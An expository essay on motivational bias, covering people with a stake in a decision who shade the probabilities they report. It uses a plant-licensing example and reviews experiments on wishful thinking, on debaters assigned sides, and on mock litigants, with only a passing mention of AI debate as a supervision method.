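# Motivational Bias in Probabilities Elicited from People and AI Debaters with a Stake in the Decision

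## What a stake does to a stated probability

Decision analysis is a set of methods for choosing between options with uncertain results. An analyst lists the possible results of each option, assigns each result a probability and a value, and finds the option with the highest expected value (the average of the values, weighted by the probabilities). Records and experiments seldom supply all the probabilities, so analysts get the rest through elicitation, a structured interview or survey in which people state probabilities based on what they know. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers such judgments a potentially valuable addition to other evidence for public policy, but notes that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction.

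People who know enough to estimate a probability often have money, standing or loyalty at stake in the decision that uses their estimate. Motivational bias is the distortion of a person's judgment, deliberate or not, by how desirable they find an event, consequence or option. Decision analysts were writing about it by the early 1970s. The same problem arises in AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner.

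### Who supplies which number

The probabilities and the values in a decision analysis usually come from different people. *The DiAMOND trial protocol*, for example, describes a decision aid for pregnant women who have had a caesarean. Each woman reads descriptions of the possible outcomes of a planned vaginal birth, a planned caesarean and an emergency caesarean, and rates each outcome between 0 and 1. She never sees the probabilities, which are built into a decision tree. The program combines them with her ratings and recommends the birth with the highest expected value for her. According to *What is a clinical decision analysis study?*, the probabilities in medical decision trees usually come from the research literature, with expert judgment as one fallback, and the ratings express the decision maker's preferences.

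Public decisions follow a similar pattern. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) describe experts estimating how well each option performs while decision makers say how much each kind of performance matters. The decision makers delegate the estimates to the experts. In a 1972 conference paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Spetzler and Staël von Holstein of Stanford Research Institute wrote that the analysis rests on the decision maker's own beliefs and preferences, but that the decision maker may ask somebody better informed for the probability of a particular variable and then accept or adjust it.

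The division lets a regulator use an engineer's knowledge of valves without adopting the engineer's opinion of how bad a leak would be. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate facts and values so completely. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues for abandoning the "value-free ideal" of science and protecting the integrity of expert reasoning with a different ideal. One can accept this and still object to an expert who changes a probability to get a particular decision.

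### The licensing case

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a plant. A plant that never leaks is worth +10 to the public, in whatever unit the regulator uses, and a plant that leaks is worth −90. Refusing the license is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of a leak, the expected value of licensing is

10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*,

which is above zero only while *p* is below 0.10. That figure is the decision threshold, the probability at which the recommended option changes.

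The regulator asks the sponsor's engineer, who knows the plant best, for the probability of a leak. Her credence (the probability she actually gives it) is 0.14, at which licensing has an expected value of −4 and the regulator should refuse. She states 0.08, at which the expected value is +2, so the regulator grants the license. If 0.14 was the right figure, the public is 4 units worse off in expectation than under a refusal.

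Shading is the movement of a stated probability toward the answer that helps the reporter's side, knowingly or not. The engineer has shaded by six points, and what those six points do depends on where she started:

| Engineer's credence | Stated probability | Expected value at her credence | Expected value at the stated figure | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.01 | +3 | +9 | License either way |
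| 0.14 | 0.08 | −4 | +2 | Changes from refuse to license |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | −30 | −24 | Refuse either way |

Shading by six points changes this decision only when the credence is between 0.10 and 0.16. Even then, the loss from wrongly granting the license is 100 × (*p* − 0.10), which stays below 6. Average shading across many people is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also knows how close their credences were to the threshold.

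This is less reassuring if the engineer knows the regulator's payoffs, because she can then work out the threshold and lower her stated probability as far as she needs to. From 0.40 she would have to drop more than thirty points, and the resulting license would leave the public worse off by 30. Analysts commonly run a sensitivity analysis, moving each probability across a plausible range to see whether the recommendation changes. If the range for the leak were 0.05 to 0.20, it would include the threshold, and the regulator would know that the engineer could gain by shading this number.

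The regulator's payoffs did not change. The engineer's preferences entered the calculation through the probability, the one input that was supposed to reflect only what she knew. If she values a leak at −40 where the regulator values it at −90, her threshold is 10/50, or 0.20, and at 0.14 licensing has an expected value of +3. She may hold that view sincerely, and she could argue for it openly. By stating 0.08 she gets the same result without the argument, and the regulator cannot tell from the number alone whether it comes from her belief about the valves or her opinion of how bad a leak would be.

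### Motivational bias and its types

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define motivational biases as those in which the desirability or undesirability of events, consequences, outcomes or choices influences judgments. They define a cognitive bias as a systematic discrepancy between the answer given by a formal rule and the answer a person gives, which can occur even when the person has no preference about the answer. For example, an engineer who doesn't care about the license may well start from an old published leak rate of 0.05, adjust too little, and arrive at 0.08, an error psychologists call anchoring. A motivational bias doesn't require an intention to deceive. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt point out that programmers underestimate how long a project will take even when nobody pressures them and they have nothing to gain from a wrong figure.

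Their review sorts motivational biases into five types. One is affect-influenced judgment, in which an emotional leaning for or against an option or outcome distorts the estimate. The evidence they cite is mostly about hazards. People's feelings lead them to see smaller risks where they see larger benefits, even though the two need not be related.

Confirmation bias is a desire to confirm what one already believes, and it leads people to gather and use evidence selectively without noticing. It can affect an analysis before anyone asks for a probability. An engineer convinced that the design is sound may never list the flood that would break the seals, so nobody will ask how probable that flood is. Confirmation bias is a slightly odd fit among the five, since a person can want to be right without gaining anything from the decision.

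People give a positive event a higher probability when they find it desirable. This is wishful thinking, or optimism bias, and the review finds it in games of chance, expert foresight exercises and estimates of project cost and duration. Its classification is disputed. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) classifies optimism bias as cognitive, a general human tendency, and calls the bias that comes from interests strategic misrepresentation. The two classifications would agree about a planner whose optimism disappeared once she stopped wanting the project.

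In the bias called undesirability of a negative event, an assessor wants to be cautious about something harmful and states a higher probability than the evidence warrants. One passage of the review describes the bias as giving undesirable events lower probabilities, but the review's definition and examples, such as deliberately "conservative" environmental risk assessments, point to higher ones. If a risk is the product of three factors and the assessor doubles each, the resulting risk is eight times too large. Caution can also cause the opposite error in the licensing case, where a safety officer who believes the probability is 0.08 but states 0.14 to be prudent makes the regulator turn down a plant worth +2.

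The sponsor's engineer illustrates the bias called desirability of an option. The reporter favors one alternative and adjusts the probabilities, consequences, values or weights so that it wins, and may even leave a competing alternative off the list. This can look just like wishful thinking, because an engineer who wants the license and a neighbor who simply hopes for no leak will both tend to state a low probability of a leak. An engineer from a rival firm shows the difference. She also hopes that nothing leaks, but she wants the regulator to refuse the license, so she has reason to state a high probability. In 2015, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found "only anecdotal evidence" for this type of bias, such as biased probabilities in risk assessments at Defra, the British environment ministry. It had the least evidence of the types they reviewed, although it is the closest to the problem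 of the interested expert.

### Misreporting and self-persuasion

A stake can distort a stated probability in two ways. In misreporting, the stated number differs from the reporter's credence, as when the engineer believes 0.14 but writes down 0.08. In self-persuasion, having a side to argue changes the credence itself. After a year of defending the design to journalists and inspectors, the engineer has come to believe 0.08, and she reports it faithfully.

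Whether the engineer misreports her belief or has persuaded herself, the regulator receives the same figure and makes the same mistake. The two cases differ in how she would act on her belief. Suppose she can buy a ticket for 10 dollars that pays 100 dollars if the plant leaks. If she believes the probability of a leak is 0.14, the ticket is worth 14 dollars to her and she should buy it. If she believes it is 0.08, the ticket is worth 8 dollars and she should decline. Methods for eliciting private probabilities could therefore uncover a misreporter's 0.14, but from a self-persuaded engineer they would at best recover the 0.08 she has already given.

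Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1972) describe a bias as a discrepancy between a person's responses and an accurate description of that person's underlying knowledge. This definition fits misreporting directly, but it covers self-persuasion only if "knowledge" means the evidence the engineer has seen, not what she now believes based on it.

Research on large construction projects makes a similar distinction. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) attributes the underreporting of project risk to optimism bias, which it treats as self-deception, and strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberate. It finds that optimism explains more where political and organizational pressure is low, and misrepresentation explains more where pressure is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* describes the same pattern for project size, with strategic misrepresentation as the likely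 main source of bias in big projects that have top management's attention. Optimism bias only partly matches self-persuasion, because it affects most people regardless of which side they are on, if any, whereas a self-persuaded engineer would have shifted the other way if the plant's opponents had hired her.

Delusion and deception are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) treats them as complementary explanations for failed infrastructure projects and concedes that researchers often struggle to separate them in practice. A budget overrun looks the same whether the planners deceived themselves or the ministry, so an investigator needs some evidence of what the planners believed at the time.

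### A stake in the decision and a stake in the outcome

A stake in the decision is a gain or loss that depends on whether the regulator licenses the plant. The engineer has one because her firm wins a contract as soon as the license is granted, whatever happens to the plant afterwards. A stake in the outcome depends on whether the plant leaks. She has one if she is liable for the damage or owns a house downstream.

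Different stakes can give the same person reasons to misstate a probability in opposite directions. A bonus for the license gives the engineer a reason to state a low probability. If she expects to be blamed for a leak she failed to predict, she has a reason to state a high one. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein recognized both motives, writing that some subjects want to influence the decision while others expect to be judged by the outcome, like the sales manager who forecasts low so that actual sales will make him look good. They also noticed experts who hide part of their uncertainty because someone in their position is supposed to know.

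A stake in the outcome can distort a probability even when the reporter is perfectly honest, if the analyst infers the probability from bets. Say the engineer will have 100 units of wealth if the plant does not leak and 50 if it does, and an extra unit is worth twice as much to her at 50 as at 100. A small bet that pays out on a leak then works as insurance, because the money arrives when she needs it most. With a credence of 0.14, the price per unit of payout at which she is indifferent is

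(0.14 × 2) / (0.14 × 2 + 0.86 × 1) ≈ 0.25.

An analyst who reads that price as her probability will be off by eleven points, even though she answered honestly and holds no mistaken belief. Kadane and Winkler showed that an expert's stakes in the events themselves can affect the probabilities elicited with lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, three standard methods that attach a payoff to the expert's answer.

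### Why correction is difficult

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide cognitive biases into those that are easy to correct and those that are hard. The easy ones can be corrected with logic or by breaking the question into parts. For example, someone who rates "a strike and a flood" as more likely than "a flood" will usually accept the error on seeing the rule for joint probabilities. They consider all motivational biases hard to correct, and the licensing case suggests why. An engineer who states 0.08 for a leak and 0.92 for no leak has broken no rule of probability, so the analyst has no error to show her. She either knows she is misreporting or has persuaded herself that 0.08 is right.

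Although stated firmly, the 2015 claim that motivational bias is hard to correct rested mostly on the judgment of two experienced analysts. The same review says that hypothetical bets and scoring rules (payment formulas that reward accuracy) can reduce the bias, but calls the testing of such remedies a virtually unexplored field. Only scoring rules had been tested in experiments, with mixed results.

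Renooij (2001), in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, is more optimistic. She holds that analysts can often overcome motivational bias by explaining to the expert that they want an honest assessment, not a promise. She also cites no test of this. Her example is an expert who believes that his job depends on the success of the project. The explanation could well help someone who fears that the firm will hold him to his number. It does nothing about the engineer's contract, because she already understands that 0.08 is an assessment and wants the license anyway.

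Montibeller and von Winterfeldt assume that organizations can avoid the most obvious conflicts of interest by choosing experts who have no stake. A regulator can do that only if someone outside the sponsor's firm knows the plant well enough to estimate the probability of a leak.

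## Whether wanting an outcome makes people call it likelier

Even if the sponsor's engineer had no contract to win and no say over the license, hoping that the plant would not leak might lower her estimate of the probability of a leak. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over whether this effect, called wishful thinking or desirability bias, exists.

Many surveys seem to show that people think an outcome is likelier when they want it. In 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the US presidential election, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) do not accept such figures as evidence of this effect, because some voters may like a candidate because they expect him to win, and the same news can raise both a voter's opinion of a candidate and her estimate of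 his chances. Their review therefore includes only experiments in which the researchers decided which outcome a participant would want and the participant could not affect the result. They found 17 reports of such experiments.

### Marked cards

In the standard experiment, from 1951, a psychologist named Marks gave children pairs of card packs. The children knew what share of each pack was picture cards (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%). In one pack of each pair a picture card won the child a point, and in the other it lost a point. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child really expected to pick a picture. When 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point.

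Irwin ran the same game with undergraduates two years later and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them. The psychologist Rotter objected that people in such a game have no need to separate what they expect from what they wish. Later experimenters responded by telling participants to be accurate, paying them for accuracy, or both.

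Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults and calculated that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when the participant wanted it. At that ratio, if half the participants predict a card that would lose them money, about 69% predict one that would win them money. The ratio was 2.09 in the experiments that encouraged accuracy and 2.31 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

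All of these participants had to say yes or no, whereas a decision analyst asks for a probability. When half the cards are marked, both answers are equally likely to be right, so a participant can predict the outcome they want and still know that its probability is 0.5. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) call this biased guessing, and the five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* support it as an explanation. The review by Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cites evidence from games of chance for wishful thinking, but that evidence concerns predicted outcomes, so it gives weaker support for a bias in probabilities.

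Experimenters who asked for a probability or a confidence rating in the same kind of game found almost no effect on average. The table gives Krizan and Windschitl's three averages as *g*, the difference between the two groups' mean answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants gave | Samples | People | Average effect | 95% interval |
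|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no predictions, games of chance | 12 | 841 | odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Likelihood judgments, games of chance | 9 | 286 | *g* = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Likelihood judgments, more realistic events | 5 | 409 | *g* = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

### The case against the effect

One objection to the second row is that a pack with a known share of marked cards leaves no room for optimism. *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1993) left a little more. In four experiments, people looked at a two-colored grid or a jar of beads in two colors and estimated the probability of drawing one of the colors at random. Their estimates were no higher when drawing that color would bring a gain than when it would bring a loss, and in two of the experiments the difference leaned toward pessimism.

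Bar-Hillel and Budescu next used stories about contests, such as two firms competing for a contract. Making one contestant more attractive, for instance by having participants imagine that they held stock in the firm, did not raise its stated chances. Promising a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular contestant won did raise them, but only slightly (*g* = 0.15). Even this small effect may not have come from wanting the win, because a prize also draws attention to one contestant, and attention alone might make a win seem more likely. In the last experiment, the ticket depended on whether the Dow Jones index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Participants who wanted a large move gave it no higher probability than those who wanted a small one. They could also win $20 for accuracy, and Bar-Hillel and Budescu suspected that this had suppressed any bias.

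The average in the third row of the table counts less against wishful thinking, but it isn't strong support for it. It leaves out two of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's experiments, neither of which found a significant effect, because their report gave too little information to calculate an effect size. Results vary widely across the five remaining samples. The largest effect came from one of two experiments by Price, who split participants into two arbitrary teams for a dart game. After watching everyone throw once, participants gave the probability that one player would beat another. The two teams' estimates differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, with each team favoring its own side (*g* = 1.30 and 0.67 in the two experiments). In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, participants could earn up to $8 and earned more if their teammate won. They were too optimistic about the teammate in easy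 categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, and the overall effect was slightly negative.

Krizan and Windschitl also offer a reason to expect less bias in forecasts than in other judgments. People who flatter their own character seldom face a test of it, but forecasters know they will learn the outcome and may dread being wrong or disappointed. This should reduce bias less in the engineer's estimate than in a forecast of tomorrow's weather, because a leak would not prove her estimate of 0.08 wrong.

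### Fans, losses and pay for accuracy

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from sports fans. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed fans through a season and found them as optimistic about their favorite teams after four months as after four weeks. The fans were paid for accuracy and got plenty of feedback. The paper argues that experience helps people tell strong teams from weak ones but also gives them material for justifying the prediction they prefer. Fans choose their teams, so the problem with Roosevelt's supporters could arise here too. Massey and his coauthors tried to address it by using differences in which teams people preferred and which teams played each other, and they attribute the optimism to desire.

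The strongest experimental evidence comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 people. The researchers suspected that earlier laboratory work had found so little wishful thinking because it mostly offered people gains, while the beliefs that look most like wishful thinking in ordinary life concern things people fear.

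Engelmann and colleagues' first experiment had 60 participants. A striped patch appeared on a screen, for 150 milliseconds according to their 2022 discussion paper, and each person said whether it tilted left or right. One direction of tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. The answer could not prevent the shock, and a correct answer could earn money, so participants did best by reporting the tilt as accurately as possible. Someone who wanted to believe that no shock was coming would make more mistakes on the patterns that threatened one and fewer on the harmless patterns. The researchers measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pattern.

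The other experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task:

| Experiment | People | Threat and task | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Shock; tilt of one patch | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Loss of money; tilt of one patch | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Loss of money; a sequence of patches | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Loss of money; which color has more dots | 8.5 |

Averaged over these participants, accuracy was 78.1% on harmless patterns and 69.8% on threatening ones. A repeat of the first experiment with 50 people gave the same main result. The team also checked whether fear merely made people careless. Accuracy in trials without a threat was between the other two figures, as expected if people were thinking wishfully.

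The gap in accuracy is larger than the shift in any one judgment, because it combines extra mistakes on threatening patterns with extra correct answers on harmless ones. If the wish shifts answers equally for both kinds of pattern, the shift is half the gap, or about 2 points in the first experiment and 8 in the second. The first experiment also asked for probabilities and paid participants under a rule that rewarded honest reporting. On average, participants gave a 48.6% probability that they had seen the threatening pattern, which appeared half the time. Fear alone can therefore lead people to lower a stated probability, here by about 1.4 percentage points.

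These participants were judging something they had just seen, so their task was more like that of an engineer reading an unclear inspection photograph than that of one forecasting next year's weather at the site.

The fifth experiment, with 600 people, tested the idea about losses directly. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever one kind of pattern appeared. The other half started without that money and gained 50 pence whenever the paying pattern appeared, so both groups could expect £8. Participants facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while those facing gains showed the opposite bias, of about 5 points, missing some of the patterns that paid.

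Hedging may explain the reversal. A person who predicts "no gain" collects the accuracy bonus if the gain doesn't come, much as someone whom a leak would hurt can insure against it by betting that it will happen. The reversal was smaller and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk seekers, which is consistent with hedging.

Engelmann and colleagues think the contrast between losses and gains helps to explain why economists have found mixed evidence of wishful thinking. By their account, Mayraz found it in an unpublished experiment, a later team that tried to replicate that experiment found pessimism, Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, and Barron found none. But the contrast doesn't explain every result, because Bar-Hillel and Budescu compared a gain with a loss in their grids and jars and still found no effect.

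### Ambiguous evidence

Engelmann and colleagues wrote down a model of how a frightened person might choose what to believe. She starts with an honest probability *p* that the threatening pattern appeared, and settles on a lower one:

chosen probability = *p* − σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

Here *Z* is how bad the shock would be, *q* is its probability once the threatening pattern has appeared, and σ is how much she minds waiting for it. *M* is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of believing something other than what she saw, which grows as the picture gets clearer. The formula implies that people deceive themselves more when the threat is worse, and less when the evidence is clearer or the prize for accuracy is larger.

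Only the prediction that clearer evidence would reduce wishful thinking was supported throughout. In each of the first four experiments, people showed more wishful thinking on harder patterns. With shocks, the gap was 2.4 points on the easiest patterns and about 8 on the hardest. In the second experiment, raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Raising the prize for accuracy from 10 pence to £8 barely changed the gap, which was 16.6 points with the small prize and 17.0 with the large one. Simmons and Massey had already found that football fans remained optimistic about their home team even when offered up to $50 for accuracy.

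A larger prize reduced wishful thinking only where people could get better evidence by making more effort. In the fourth experiment, they could count the dots if they took the time. Among those who said they sometimes counted, a larger prize reduced wishful thinking. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking at either prize. Since participants chose whether to count, the counters may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that people believe what comforts them as far as the evidence permits, without calculating what they might lose by being wrong. If so, an analyst could gain more by sending the engineer back to the maintenance records than by offering her a bonus.

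An experiment by Klein, which Krizan and Windschitl include in their average, shows that a small amount of evidence can increase bias. Participants would receive $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round, two-person contest at estimating numbers of dots. Those who knew nothing about the contest gave unbiased probabilities. Others first learned who had won the opening round. This was weak evidence, but they interpreted it in favor of the result they wanted.

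### As much bias as the conclusion needs

People with a stake in a real decision often have a particular number to reach, but in most of these experiments participants who wanted an outcome did not. Boiney, Kennedy and Nye (1997), in *Instrumental Bias in Motivated Reasoning*, studied business forecasts and decisions about new products. They found that people with a preferred conclusion biased their estimates more when the conclusion needed more support, but stayed within what they could regard as reasonable. These people were at least as confident in their estimates as people with no preference. They also said they would use the estimates for other purposes, which suggests that at least some had persuaded themselves.

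Average shading is an even poorer measure of harm when people shade their probabilities only as much as they need to. Suppose ten engineers have credences for a leak of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. All of them want the plant licensed, none can defend a shift of more than six percentage points, and the regulator grants the license if the reported probability is below 0.10. The first four are already below the threshold. The engineers at 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15 report 0.09, and the other three can't reach the threshold, so they have no reason to shade. Average shading is only 1.2 points, yet three of the six refusals have become licenses. If all ten had shaded by exactly 1.2 points, only the engineer at 0.11 would have changed the decision.

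### How much to expect from a preference alone

The experiments suggest allowing between zero and about five points for bias in someone who merely hopes for an outcome. The low end applies when the person can read the probability off known frequencies. The high end comes from Price's dart players, whose teams differed by up to 10 points, or 5 per team if both were equally biased. An average effect of *g* = 0.20 is in the same range. If estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, it equals a 3-point difference between people who want opposite outcomes. Engelmann and colleagues found larger shifts in their second experiment, but those were in right and wrong answers about a flashed pattern, and they warn that their effect sizes depend heavily on context.

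If an engineer's credence is 0.14 and wishful thinking lowers it by three percentage points, the engineer reports 0.11 to the regulator, and the plant still gets no license. A report of 0.08 would be a six-point shift, which is more than wishful thinking usually produces. An analyst who somehow knew both the credence and the reported figure would have reason to check whether a contract or public position explains the difference.

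However, adding three points to every hopeful person's estimate would make some estimates less accurate, because some participants in Engelmann and colleagues' data consistently leaned toward the outcome they feared. A person's wishful thinking in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half, so it is partly a stable trait.

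## What happens to factual beliefs when people are assigned a side

The sponsor's engineer hopes that the plant will not leak, and her firm also expects her to argue before a regulator that it won't. Engineers who argue for a plant probably give lower probabilities of a leak than engineers who argue against it. But engineers choose their employers, so this difference alone can't show how arguing for a side affects their estimates.

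Researchers assign sides at random so that two large groups start with nearly the same average credence. A difference that appears after the assignment is then due to the side. The side gap is the difference between the average credences of two groups assigned to opposite sides of one question.

### Debaters who drew their side by lot

Tournament debaters argue whichever side they draw. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used this practice in *Self-Persuasion*, surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Two were held in person in 2019, in Munich and Rotterdam, and two were held online during the pandemic, organized from Amsterdam and London. Their 2021 discussion paper of the same title describes the procedure in detail.

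Most of the debaters were students, and on average they had more than two years of debating experience. In each round everyone received the same motion, such as "This House regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement". In each room two teams of two spoke for the motion (the proposition) and two against it (the opposition). The teams had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. After about an hour of speeches, experienced adjudicators ranked the teams.

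The researchers asked debaters for probabilities at the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions. They asked again after the 15 minutes of preparation, and once more when the debate ended, before the adjudicators announced the ranking. They asked each debater about a different fact each time, and added decoy questions at the start so that nobody could guess the motions. Some questions were about facts that would help one side. For the motion on free movement, one question was whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Where a fact favored the opposition, the researchers subtracted the answer from 100, so a higher number always meant a belief more convenient for the proposition.

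To measure confidence in the side, another question asked debaters for the probability that the proposition would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms. The question left out their own room, so they could not justify a high answer by their own skill.

Debaters could win a cash prize for each answer, with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater whose credence was 0.63 had a 76.7% chance of the prize if she reported 0.63 and a 69.9% chance if she reported 0.89. The answers were confidential, so misreporting a probability could not help anyone win a debate.

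| When the debaters answered | Side gap on facts (points) | Side gap on confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the tournament | 0.1 | not asked |
| After 15 minutes of preparation | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| After the debate | 5.1 | 7.9 (online only) |
| Second day of the tournament | 4.1 (online only) | not asked |

According to the published article's *Online Appendix* (2022), people later assigned to the proposition averaged 50.2 at the start, and those later assigned to the opposition averaged 50.1. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by 7.2 points on questions with a checkable answer. The standard error is about 1.1 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap.

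If both sides moved equally, each debater shifted by about 3.6 points on average. This can be checked against the adjudicators at the online tournaments, who knew the motions and answered the same factual questions but had no side. They averaged 54.6, while the proposition averaged 60.5 and the opposition 51.5. The midpoint of the two sides is 56.0, and Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides persuaded themselves equally. (Their discussion paper prints the two sides' averages in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since the appendix reports an online gap of 8.9 points in the proposition's favor.) The adjudicators are a benchmark for what people believe without a side, but their beliefs were not especially close to the truth. Across all four tournaments, the correct answer favored the proposition only about 47% of the time.

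### Misreporting or self-persuasion

The debaters had little reason to misreport their credences, since doing so lost them money on average and gained them nothing in the debate. They might still have misreported to stay in role or to please the researchers, and this could in principle explain the gap. When the researchers asked at the end what the study was about, 19% of those who answered guessed self-persuasion. Without those debaters, the gap before the debate was still 6.9 points.

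The second-day answers are harder to explain as misreporting. At the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions they had asked at the start. By then the debaters had argued about several other motions, and the debates related to most of the questions were over. Debaters who wanted to look consistent also had a reason to repeat their original answers. The side gap was still 4.1 points. Nobody followed the debaters beyond the second day, so it is unknown how long such a shift lasts.

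An hour of hearing the other side in debate did little to close the gap. On facts, it narrowed by about two points, a change that chance could easily produce. On confidence, it widened by about one point, from 6.9 to 7.9, among the online debaters, the only ones who answered that question afterwards. That change is also well within chance. The gap among all debaters beforehand was 5.9, so comparing that figure with 7.9 would overstate the increase.

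After debating, the debaters recognized more arguments for the opposing side, but they kept most of the shift in their factual beliefs toward their own side. Online, the average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 after it, and the share of arguments favoring their own side fell from 57.0% to 54.5%.

Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched the proposition gave answers 4.6 points more favorable to it than other debaters did. This gap was smaller than the effect of the side they had drawn 15 minutes earlier, although the debaters were a fairly liberal group with limited political variety. After the debate, the political gap was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest it shrank because the debate kept reinforcing debaters' assigned sides but not their politics, which many were arguing against.

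To measure values as well, the researchers had each debater divide money between a neutral charity and one that supported a side of the motion. Their 2019 working paper, which covers only the tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam, reported that debaters gave more to the charity on their own side. In the full sample, the gap was a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale before the debate, indistinguishable from zero, and a fifth of a step afterward, small but statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the online debaters rushed this question, which was the last and most complicated in the survey. On this evidence, being assigned a side changed what debaters thought was true more reliably than what they were willing to support.

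### Experience, prizes and topics

Schwardmann and colleagues compared debaters above and below the median in years of debating and in past success at large tournaments. In the online tournaments, they also varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros. The gaps below were measured before the debate.

| Group | Side gap on facts (points) | Side gap on confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 10.0 | 5.8 |
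| More experienced | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Less successful | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| More successful | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Prize of 5 euros | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Prize of 50 euros | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted less than half as much as those of other debaters, but they were just as biased about the strength of their side's case. Experience may not have caused the difference on facts, because debaters whose factual beliefs shift less may stay in the sport longer.

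A prize ten times as large did not reduce the gap on facts, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 5 points to an increase of about 7, so the larger prize could have removed most of the gap without the experiment detecting it. Each debater also had little financial reason to report their exact credence. Under the payment rule, moving an answer four points away from it lowers the chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is 50 euros. The gap on confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 with the larger prize, but this could also be due to chance.

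The gap on facts also varied considerably between topics. On a motion to support the use of private military companies against terrorism, it was more than three times the average. On a motion to take over privately owned homes in a housing shortage, it was reversed, with debaters slightly less inclined to believe the facts that helped them. Some facts probably mattered more to the arguments than others, which may explain the variation.

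The adjudicators, whom the researchers paid to predict the two sides' answers, expected these effects. They predicted a gap of 10.5 points on facts, while the actual gap among online debaters was 7.8, and their prediction for confidence was within half a point. Debaters come from the same community as the adjudicators, so many of them presumably knew about the effect too, but it still occurred.

### Plaintiffs and defendants

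Economists and lawyers studied self-persuasion in mock litigation before anyone surveyed debaters. In their standard case, a plaintiff is suing for $100,000 after an accident between a motorcyclist and a driver. Two participants, one for each party, read the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence. They have 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each party pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they fail, the plaintiff receives what a judge awarded after reading the same file. Before negotiating, both participants predict the judge's award, and they earn money or course credit for coming close.

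Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that in their earlier experiments, people assigned to be plaintiffs predicted that the judge would award almost twice as much as defendants predicted. When they ran the case again with business students, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants' among the 26 pairs who received no help in correcting the bias. The judge had awarded $30,560. Over the whole experiment, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs who settled and $41,800 in pairs who did not.

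The litigants' predictions are more like the engineer's probability of a leak than the debaters' answers are, because the litigants, like the engineer, are predicting the thing they are arguing about. A debater on free movement gives an opinion about a survey he may never mention in his speech.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) tested when the bias arises. Some of their 94 participants learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the case file, and the others learned it afterwards. All of them read the same file and knew their role before making their predictions. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that learning the role first increased the difference between the two parties' predictions by $25,491, or 0.93 standard deviations.

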